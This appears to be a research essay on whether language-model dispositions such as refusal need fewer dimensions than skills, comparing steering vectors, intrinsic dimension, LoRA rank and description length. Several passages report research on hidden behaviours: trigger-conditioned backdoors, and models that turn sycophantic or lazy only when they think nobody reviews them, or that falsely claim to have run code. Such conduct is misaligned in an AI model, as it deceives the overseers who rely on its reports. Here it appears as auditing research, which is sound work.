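# Are Behavioral Dispositions in Language Models Lower-Dimensional than Their Capabilities?

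## What it means to count the dimensions of a trait or a skill

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns from a vast body of text and becomes a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then uses example conversations and rewards for good answers to turn the base model into an assistant. The assistant has skills, such as solving an equation or recalling who wrote a novel, and habits, such as refusing certain requests or agreeing too readily with the user.

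Simple interventions can change some of those habits. The best-known case is refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes one pattern of internal numbers that causes refusal when added and prevents it when removed. Such results suggest that traits are generally governed by a few dimensions each, while skills such as mathematics involve a great many.

The weak claim about traits is that researchers can control many of them using few directions each. The strong claim is that traits need fewer dimensions than skills when both are measured in the same way. A study that only steers one trait with one vector supports just the weak claim. The strong claim could fail even if one direction were enough to control each trait, since the same might be true of skills.

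### Dispositions and capabilities

Suppose an assistant's pre-training text included locksmithing manuals. The assistant correctly explains how to pick a common door lock when the prompt presents the request as a question from a locksmith's exam, but it declines when a user asks bluntly. Explaining the method is a capability, which is something the model can do when set to do it, while declining is a disposition, which is something the model tends to do when it could do otherwise. Retraining could reverse the disposition without teaching the model anything new about locks. A model that never saw the manuals would also fail to explain the method, but changing its dispositions would not fix that.

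*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "propensity" to mean disposition. Ordinary test scores tend to mix capability with disposition. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, so a low score on those tasks partly reflects its disposition. What a model can do can also differ greatly from what it ordinarily does. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), 300 ordinary responses from three models contained no instance of one kind of solution, although the models could reconstruct such content when researchers tried to extract it.

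*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a sample of outputs does not uniquely identify the disposition behind it. For example, a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears will look well-behaved in every test that lacks the trigger. An experiment on "honesty" therefore measures honest-looking answers to its own prompts, which may or may not reflect a general disposition.

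A few traits are partly skills. Checking one's own work involves both a tendency to reread an answer unprompted and the ability to find mistakes in it. Similarly, to admit uncertainty, a model must first estimate whether its answer is right and then report any doubt rather than hide it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models can make such estimates and that the estimates improve with scale. A single direction that makes a model express doubt more often may not change its ability to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

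Traits can also be hard to instil. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) reports that three ways of training dispositions into models of roughly 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters all failed. The cleanest attempt scored 0.683 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, then fell to 0.516 on fresh data. The models may have lacked the abilities that the dispositions require, but the result does not establish that.

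### Weights, activations and directions

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in a typical mid-sized model. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, a feed-forward block processes each token separately, and both add their output to the list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

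A direction is a fixed pattern across those 4,096 numbers, treated as a vector. Projecting an activation onto a direction gives one number, which measures how much of the pattern the activation contains. A subspace contains all the combinations of a given set of directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in that set.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction. Early support came from word embeddings, which gave each word one fixed list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave a result near "queen". Elhage and colleagues popularized the modern version of the hypothesis in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

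Those papers mean such different things by the linear representation hypothesis that *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses. The claim that networks represent every feature as a direction has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. (Even this is arguable, since *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such circles can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional.) If the claim covers only some features, almost nothing could refute it. Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a named model, layer, feature and dataset, and one of their examples shows how much the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, on a network that had learned the board game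 Othello. The probes could distinguish black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but "my" stones from "your" stones with 99%.

Directions also interfere with one another. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), this works as long as few features are active at once. Overlap has side effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites a case where pushing a model toward positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

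In 2026, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution proposed research into this kind of structure. They reason that pre-training text comes from particular people in particular situations, so one fact about a writer's conduct helps to predict others, and a network trained to predict that text should learn traits in coupled groups. They think a single axis from good to evil is too simple, and that nobody could understand a trillion separate weights. They hope that something in between, perhaps a thousand or so dimensions, can describe how behaviors hang together, though that number is a working guess rather than a measurement. They also worry that bad behavior might move into dimensions nobody is monitoring.

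### Six counts

"Dimension" has at least six meanings in this literature. Each is measured in different units, and a low count under one meaning does not imply a low count under another.

One option is to count the trainable values in an update to the weights. Freeze the original weights $\theta_0$, choose a random matrix $R$, and train only a short list $z$ of $k$ numbers:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Rz$$

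The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $k$ that reaches a set share of full fine-tuning performance, usually 90%. It depends heavily on the share chosen. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses a similar method, training randomly chosen parameters, and finds that training 10 to 100 of them recovers up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands.

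Other studies report the rank of the update. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $B$ is 4,096 by $r$, $A$ is $r$ by 4,096, and the update has rank at most $r$. Even a rank-one update has 8,192 trainable values for that one matrix, and a model has many matrices. Because an update may contain many very weak directions, some researchers prefer the stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_{\max}^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the update's singular values, which measure the strengths of its separate directions.

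Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. To strengthen a behavior, one adds a steering vector $v$ to the activation $h$. To suppress it, one removes the part of $h$ that lies along the unit vector $\hat v$, an operation called directional ablation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

With $k$ independent directions stacked as the rows of a matrix $V$, ablation becomes $h' = (I - P)h$, where $P = V^\top (V V^\top)^{-1} V$ projects onto their subspace. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behavior. As directions are added, control should strengthen, or at least not weaken, up to that number and then level off.

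They require both interventions to work. Adding a vector shows that it is enough to produce the behavior, but the vector might act through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. Removing it tests for that. They also count only coherent responses as successes, because a model that produces gibberish has also stopped refusing. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that directional ablation caused one model to produce such gibberish.

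Even a clear count of dimensions depends on whether it is taken from behavior or from activations. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) covers five traits, among them autonomy, persistence and deference. In the model's behavior, they moved together along what looked like a single dimension of agency. But their steering vectors were nearly at right angles in the residual stream, with no pair above a cosine similarity of 0.086, so the same traits count as five dimensions in the activations.

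A probe gives another count, the number of directions needed to read a property or to erase it. A count of one cannot distinguish a trait like "this statement is honest" from a skill like "this number is prime". A linear probe for any yes-or-no property uses one direction by construction, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* notes that removing the direction between the average activations of the two classes removes all linearly readable information about the label. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and only an intervention can establish use. A failed probe doesn't rule out linear storage, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a network may store features linearly without a linear probe being able to recover them.

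Some researchers skip the behavior and ask how many directions carry the variance in a set of activations. The usual measure is the participation ratio, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If the variances along three directions are 8, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, which is 100/66, or about 1.5. The rank is 3, because all three directions have some variance. The participation ratio depends only on the variances, so one of the two weak directions could still determine what the model does.

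The measure has practical traps too. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that it comes out too low when samples are few. Under simplifying assumptions the estimate $\hat\gamma$ relates to the true value $\gamma$ by

$$\frac{1}{\hat\gamma} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

for $P$ inputs and $Q$ neurons. With 50 prompts and 4,096 neurons, a true dimension of 100 would appear as about 33. A few extreme activations distort variance counts as well. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), models with such outliers needed only one or two components to cover 50 to 90% of the variance at the affected layers, where others needed hundreds.

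The variance count may also be largely unrelated to skill. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small 12-layer models and forced every layer to point toward the final output. This reduced the effective dimension of the middle layers from about twenty-five to fourteen, with no change on three standard language measures. A different modification roughly doubled the effective dimension at the same quality.

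The last count is in bits. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches that score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

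Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, but any program that works gives an upper bound. The program may contain a compressed prompt, a small set of training examples or an adapter, so very different methods can be compared on one scale. The different counts can differ widely for the same method. For example, a single steering vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, provides one dimension of control but takes about 8 kilobytes to describe.

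### Control and computation

Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection of its activations $h$ onto a direction $w$ exceeds a threshold. Its refusals have one control dimension, because pushing activations along $w$ makes it refuse everything and removing $w$ makes it refuse nothing. But the projection must be high for a request to forge a prescription and low for a question about how pharmacists spot forgeries, and the model may need its whole network to compute it.

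A model that judges whether a number is prime could also finish with one projection and one threshold. A researcher could then flip its verdicts with one vector, but that would not make arithmetic one-dimensional. Comparing the control dimensions of a trait with the computational dimensions of a skill is therefore unfair, because it would favor the strong claim whether or not that claim is true.

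Oskin's models show the separation in a small but real transformer. The unembedding reads the answer along one axis. Attention, which combines information across tokens, writes at 75 to 96 degrees to that axis at every layer. On average, the final answer becomes the top prediction only around layer 9 of 12. The off-axis work is essential, since rotating attention's values 10 degrees toward the answer axis did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size.

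*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes something similar in a different kind of network, which had to track its location and stop for rewards. The network could track its location with only the four leading components of its activity, but it needed fifteen for full performance. The leading components directed when the network stopped, but an analysis limited to them missed key parts of the computation.

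### Elicitation and acquisition

Training can bring out an ability a model already has (elicitation) or teach it a skill or fact it lacked (acquisition), and the change in performance can look the same either way. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, stress that both can start from the same score, because an ability that a model never displays looks just like one it does not have. They propose to distinguish the two by the information that training adds. Their measure is the number of bits needed to encode the training answers while the model learns, minus the number the finished model would need to encode as many new answers.

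*Bits That Count* applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension and other tasks, and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Sometimes a single example is enough. *LIMO* (2025) makes the corresponding argument for mathematical reasoning, where a few hundred worked examples can bring out knowledge from pre-training. The tiny parameter counts in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* also concern abilities that were already latent.

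The most serious threat to the strong claim is that it may rest on an unfair comparison. Changing a disposition typically draws on behavior the model can already produce, such as refusals or flattery. If a researcher compares that with teaching the model a new language, the trait will look low-dimensional, but this may be because the model only had to select an existing behavior instead of learning a new one. It is fairer to compare a shift in disposition with eliciting a skill the model already has.

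Researchers disagree about how much of post-training is elicitation. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model could already do. Critics whom Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of further training, which is hard to explain if training only surfaces existing abilities. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' own measurements, getting the best performance out of a pre-trained checkpoint could take programs of megabytes to gigabytes, while after post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. This suggests that the "dimension" of a skill depends heavily on which checkpoint the researcher starts from.

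### Three questions for every result

Researchers may count the dimensions of a trait or a skill as a rank, a number of steering directions or a number of bits. These are different quantities. Two results are comparable only if they use the same count and the same threshold for success.

A low dimension count describes the skill itself if the model did not already have the ability, but if it did, the count describes only how many dimensions it takes to switch the skill on.

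The number of dimensions probably depends on how broad the trait or skill is. "Refuses harmful requests" is one decision on one family of prompts, while "mathematics" covers everything from long division to topology, so mathematics would probably need more dimensions even if traits and skills had the same structure. Breadth also matters within a single trait. Wang and colleagues found that one direction was enough for safety refusals, but five did not reliably control refusal in general. A fair test of the strong claim would compare a broad trait with a broad skill, and a narrow trait with a narrow skill, such as declining to give medical advice with converting Fahrenheit to Celsius.

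## Intrinsic dimension and description length

Researchers measured how few dimensions a neural network needs to learn a skill several years before anyone controlled refusal with a single direction. Most networks have far more weights than they need, so Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many adjustable numbers a task requires. They trained networks inside random low-dimensional slices of the space of possible weights and looked for the fewest dimensions that still allowed a good solution.

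### Training in a random subspace

The method freezes a network's $D$ starting weights, $\theta_0$, and trains only a list $z$ of $d$ numbers. A fixed random matrix $R$ converts $z$ into a change to all the weights, giving $\theta = \theta_0 + Rz$. The network starts out unchanged because $z$ starts at zero. The method repeats the whole run with increasing $d$ until the score reaches 90% of what ordinary training achieves.

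Li and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has 1,000 adjustable numbers. The first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten constraints leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions. A random ten-dimensional subspace will almost surely cross that set, and a nine-dimensional one will almost surely miss it. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, the number of constraints training has to satisfy.

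*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) formally defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest $d$ at which a random $d$-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. Under this strict definition, any bounded set of solutions has intrinsic dimension $D$, however large the set, because a random plane with fewer than $D$ dimensions always has some chance of missing it. Some tolerance is therefore necessary. Li and colleagues chose 90% for a more practical reason, which was that the dimension needed to match full training exactly varied widely in their experiments and could come close to $D$.

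A network with 199,210 weights needed only about 750 dimensions to classify handwritten digits. Li and colleagues then tried 20 networks of different depths and widths. The number of weights varied by a factor of 24.1, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra weights mostly added redundant solutions. The researchers also used intrinsic dimension to compare the difficulty of tasks, and found that balancing an inverted pendulum was about 100 times easier than classifying digits.

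The count depends on the target and the starting point as well as the task. According to *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, the chance that training in a random $d$-dimensional subspace reaches the target jumps from 0 to 1 as $d$ passes a threshold. That threshold is higher when the target is stricter and lower when the network starts closer to it. An assistant that occasionally flatters users is already close to one that always does, so the count for flattery would probably be low even if the mechanism behind it were complicated.

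### Low counts for language skills

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pre-trained language models, with the pre-trained weights as $\theta_0$. An ordinary random matrix was impractical, since storing one for 1,000 dimensions would have taken 1.42 terabytes for one of their larger models. They used a structured random transform, which doesn't require storing the whole matrix.

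Their two main tasks were MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases and has about 3,700 training examples, and QQP, which asks the same about pairs of questions and has about 363,000. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, two early families of language models, in two sizes each. They needed these numbers of dimensions:

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,861 | 9,295 |
| BERT-large | 2,493 | 1,389 |
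| RoBERTa-base | 1,000 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-large | 322 | 774 |

The figure of 1,861 is about 0.002% of BERT-base's roughly 110 million weights. A variant of the method that also learns how strongly to adjust each layer lowered the figure for RoBERTa-large to 207 on MRPC.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also measured a wider range of models and found that larger ones generally needed fewer dimensions. There were exceptions, such as BERT-large on MRPC, and the models differed in pre-training as well as size. In a cleaner experiment, they pre-trained a single RoBERTa-base from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks along the way. The dimension kept falling even though pre-training never used the tasks' data, and harder tasks had higher dimensions throughout. They interpret the dimension as a description length, the amount of information one must add to a pre-trained model to specify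 a task. By that reading, specifying paraphrase detection after pre-training took roughly 200 numbers, or less than a kilobyte.

These tasks all test skills, namely recognizing paraphrases, classifying reviews as positive or negative, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. A count of a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions therefore doesn't distinguish dispositions from capabilities. If a small weight update is enough to show that a trait is low-dimensional, it also shows that paraphrase detection is low-dimensional.

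The 90% rule also makes some of these numbers look more impressive than they are. In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023), a version of BERT-base with its main layers frozen scored 69.66% on MRPC, and full fine-tuning reached 84.46%. Ninety percent of the latter score is about 76%, so a model could pass the threshold with less than half of the improvement. A model gets no such head start on a task where it scores near zero before training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* avoids the problem by measuring the share of the gap that training recovers. A logistic curve fits the relation between that share and the number of trained parameters, so there is no obvious point on the curve to take as the dimension of a skill.

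The number of directions needed also depends on how they are chosen. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way, saving checkpoints, and extracted the main directions in which the weights had moved. They then trained the original model again using only those directions. With 32 trainable values per layer on most tasks, BERT averaged 81.21 across eight language tasks, against 82.13 for full fine-tuning. With the same number of random directions, it averaged 72.54. The embeddings and the final classifier stayed fully trainable, so the total count is higher than 32 per layer. Steering vectors are also chosen directions, usually extracted from the model's own activations. Comparing one chosen direction for refusal with 1,861 random ones for paraphrase detection would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference in dimension between a trait and a skill.

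The number of trainable values needed to learn a skill can depend heavily on how the training set presents its answers. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They kept the problems the same but wrote the solutions in 14 styles, and for each style they looked for the smallest LoRA adapter that reached the same accuracy. The model needed 1.49 million trainable values when the solutions were short computer programs that an interpreter ran, and 3.92 million when they were explanations of a sentence or two. When the training data gave only the final answers, it needed more than 5.2 billion, the full capacity of the adapters, so the requirement varied roughly 3,500-fold for what is nominally one skill.

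The same experiment complicates the idea that larger models need fewer dimensions. With bare answers, the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma needed about 119 million trainable values, far fewer than the 4-billion version, but it only had to reach 24.3% accuracy while the larger model had to reach 63.0%, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Size seems to help when a larger model already has more of the skill. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter model, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse.

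### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues suggested in *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* that a language model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment, meaning post-training in general, teaches it which formats to use with users. This became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their main evidence was that 1,000 examples could turn a pre-trained model into a strong instruction follower.

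If the hypothesis is right, adjusting an assistant's dispositions should be easy, but so should eliciting its mathematical ability, because the hypothesis covers abilities as well as habits. It therefore supports the weak claim about traits but gives no reason to think that traits need fewer dimensions than skills.

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis have relied mainly on evidence about skills. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) objected that further training keeps improving performance on many tasks. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that retraining only a model's output layer was not enough for good performance on GSM8K, and concluded that learning to reason is more than superficial.

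Vergara-Browne and colleagues think much of this disagreement comes from undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They answer the first objection by making the target score part of the definition, since a model can need little additional information to do a task well but a great deal to do it as well as possible. On the second, they find that retraining the output layer takes a lot of information and still gives poor accuracy, so its failure is weak evidence of how much information other ways of adapting the model would need. They also see no reason to count only linearly encoded knowledge as superficial.

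### How many bits it takes to adapt a model

Their own measure, task complexity, also has a version without a model. If $C(T_\delta)$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score unaided, the difference between that and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, the length when the program can use the model's weights, is the information the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

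The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, the first length is large and the second is small. Nobody has a good way to estimate the first, because that would require finding the shortest program that does mathematics or translation without a language model. The experiments therefore measure only the second.

Each program is a Python script together with any data it loads. Standard software libraries are free. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built the programs in three ways:

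- **Data.** The program contains some training examples, which the researchers compress using the model itself, so that text the model finds predictable takes very few bits. The program unpacks the examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- **Adapter weights.** The program contains a trained LoRA adapter, at 16 bits per value. In a second version, training also decides the rank and the numerical precision for each layer.
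- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt with a few worked examples, and sometimes an explanation of the task. The weights stay as they are.

Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, data in the middle range and adapters at the longest.

Some of the programs are very short. On GSM8K, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. The scripts for the data and prompt methods take 2,832 and 3,704 bits, so the script must have been at least about two thirds of that program. Reaching 78.4% took around 1.2 million bits, and much longer programs did not substantially improve on that score.

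For the strong claim, the most relevant comparison is between mathematics and IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows instructions a computer can check, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding commas. IFEval is closer to testing a disposition than mathematics is, because a pre-trained model can already write in lowercase and the test is mostly whether it does so when told to. For the pre-trained Olmo3-7B, IFEval needed a longer program than mathematics. The best IFEval score, 68.5%, took about 25 million bits, while the best mathematics score, 67.6%, took about 5 million. If dispositions generally needed shorter programs than skills, we would expect the reverse.

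This counts against the strong claim, but a fivefold difference is weak evidence here. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, needed about 50 billion bits for its best mathematics score, 10,000 times as many as Olmo3-7B needed on the same benchmark. Three billion weights at 16 bits each come to 48 billion bits, so the program was probably a complete retrained copy of the model. The training set compresses to only about 30 million bits, so a program that contained the data and repeated the same training would, in principle, be more than a thousand times shorter.

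Every figure of this kind is an upper bound, and that one looks very loose. The search also left out the smallest adapters, such as the 13-parameter ones used to train reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining training data with a few adjustable weights, but this did not help. They could not tell whether the programs were already close to the minimum length or the idea was poor.

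The two best scores aren't equivalent either. A randomly initialized Olmo3-7B could reach 26.6% on IFEval but only 1.1% on mathematics, presumably because even gibberish can satisfy a rule such as "do not use commas". The training sets also differed in size, with 395,000 examples for mathematics and 37,000 for instruction following, so the search for a good short program had more data to use in mathematics. Some of the instructions may also test skill as much as willingness.

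Post-training shortened the programs by orders of magnitude, and afterward programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored little better on either benchmark. The best scores also rose, and SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics. Some of this improvement may come from practice, because the post-training data for both models included the benchmarks' training material. According to Donoway and colleagues, description length does not cleanly show whether training brought out old abilities or taught new ones.

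### Dispositions under a similar test

No published study appears to measure the intrinsic dimension of a trait and a skill side by side. The closest work on traits is *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for finding bad behavior that appears only in situations an auditor might not think to test. The method trains a random share of the parameters, typically 3 to 25% of a LoRA adapter, on blatant examples of a behavior, then divides the resulting score by the score from training all of the parameters.

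In one experiment, researchers gave each of five models a different bad habit, such as sycophancy or leaving out obvious risks. The habit appeared only when the prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers. They then trained every model on every habit, without that suggestion in the prompt, updating 5% of the parameters. Four of the models recovered nearly all of their own hidden habit but did not learn the others nearly as well. The fifth model's habit was laziness, which meant completing only part of a list, and all five models struggled to learn it, including that one.

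The same pattern appeared in models that nobody had deliberately altered. Gemma3-27B tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation. Training 5% of the adapter produced this behavior about as strongly as training all of it, though the share needed was 15 to 25% in a separate comparison with other models. Teaching Gemma to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, required training at least 25%. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely says that it has run a piece of code. Training 5% of the adapter recovered 0.64 of the full effect for that behavior, and 0.00 for lashing out at the user or recommending hard drugs.

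A behavior is not necessarily easy to instill just because it is a disposition. Lying about code and lashing out are both dispositions, and Qwen can presumably write an angry sentence, but one is harder to instill than the other. The difference seems to come from whether the model already tends to behave that way, much as a skill is easier to bring out than to teach.

These results can't fairly be used to argue the opposite of the strong claim either. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training a tiny number of random parameters could bring out a good part of a skill, while Kane and colleagues found that training too small a share of the parameters taught the model nothing. But Kane and colleagues' standard run lasted only 100 steps, so it partly measures how quickly a model picks up a behavior, and they did not put any skill through the same procedure.

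## How small an adapter can carry a trait or a skill

Researchers have used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to train both traits and skills, so it allows a more direct comparison between them. Hu and colleagues introduced the method in 2021. For a weight matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, an adapter of rank $r$ has $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ trainable values. Each feed-forward matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has dimensions of 4,096 and 14,336, so it contains about 58.7 million weights. A rank-1 adapter for one of these matrices has 18,432 trainable values.

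According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a rank-1 adapter on all of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable values. Such an adapter has one direction for each of more than 200 matrices, so it is much less restrictive than a single direction in the residual stream.

### Training refusal at rank 1

Training a model to reason at length often makes it less safe, and training it to refuse harmful requests again tends to make its reasoning worse. Researchers call this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried to avoid it with a smaller update. They fine-tuned three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. They compared updating all the weights with training a rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward blocks.

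An automated judge then graded the models' responses to 310 harmful requests, while benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding measured their reasoning. Both methods made the models about equally safe. Full fine-tuning lowered their reasoning scores, but the adapter left them nearly unchanged, with slight drops in a few cases.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also compared several ranks on the 14-billion-parameter model. Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, and close to the best on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They could also limit the adapter to one of the three feed-forward matrices in 16 of the model's 48 layers, which left roughly 300,000 trainable values, with little loss in performance. The tests did not include jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, so they don't show how robust the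 refusals were.

Full fine-tuning of the same model changed most layers by an update with a stable rank of about 40 to 100, although training refusal also worked when the update to each matrix was restricted to rank one. The stable rank describes the directions that training used, which can be more than the task needs. Each example pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, and nothing in ordinary fine-tuning removes the unnecessary changes. To find out how many directions the task needs, one has to restrict the rank and see whether training still works.

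### When a small adapter spares other skills

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a simplified model in which the whole network is one matrix. The matrix starts at $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, which solves an old task such as reasoning, and is then trained on a new task such as refusal, whose solution is $\Theta_{\text{ft}}$. The inputs for the two tasks lie in perpendicular subspaces, apart from a little noise.

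In this model, full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly and forgets the old one. The new data contains noise along the directions that the old task uses, and this noise is unrelated to the new task's correct answers. Training therefore removes the matrix's response to those directions, which erases the old skill. An adapter with limited rank fits the new task first, because the largest errors are there, and it damages the old skill only if it has more rank than the new task needs.

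Let $C$ be the loss of a model that always outputs zero, $s(\cdot)$ the stable rank, and $\Delta$ the number of ranks beyond what the new task needs. The loss on the new task is at least

$$C\left(1 - \frac{r}{s(\Theta_{\text{ft}})}\right)$$

whenever that is positive, so a small adapter can't learn a high-dimensional task well. Once the rank is large enough for the new task, the loss on the old one is at most

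$$C\,\frac{\Delta}{s(\Theta_{\text{base}})}$$

plus a term that vanishes as the noise becomes small. If the old skill has a stable rank of 100, one surplus rank costs at most 1% of $C$. If it has a stable rank of 2, the same surplus could cost half. A small adapter should therefore work best when the new behavior has few dimensions and the skill to preserve has many.

This fits the results on reasoning models, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman inferred the dimensions of refusal and reasoning without measuring them. They inferred that refusal is low-dimensional from earlier work on steering, and that reasoning is high-dimensional from its complexity. The theory also describes full fine-tuning run to convergence, whereas their training stopped after five passes through the data.

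Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tested a setting where they expected the adapter to do worse. They used Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small assistant without special training in reasoning, and measured its other skills with three language-understanding tests. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and those skills. They suggest that instruction following has fewer dimensions than reasoning and so tolerates less surplus rank. That may be right, but the model was also roughly five to nine times smaller than the reasoning models, and the tests were different. If they are right, some skills are low-dimensional too, which would weaken the strong claim.

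### Mathematics at rank 1

Rank 1 is also enough to improve mathematical reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its answers are correct. With the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning. Runs with Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems gave similar results.

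They had expected this because reinforcement learning provides so little information. In the kind they used, the model writes an answer, and the training step combines a direction in weight space that would make the answer more likely with a score for how good it was. The direction doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so only the score provides information about correctness. If the score can only be right or wrong, it provides at most one bit per answer.

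The training set had about 10,000 problems, and the model wrote 32 answers to each, so training provided at most 320,000 bits of information. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million values, and networks can store about two bits per value, so it could store almost twenty times as much. By this argument, rank 1 should also be enough for a trait or any other skill if training provides as little information.

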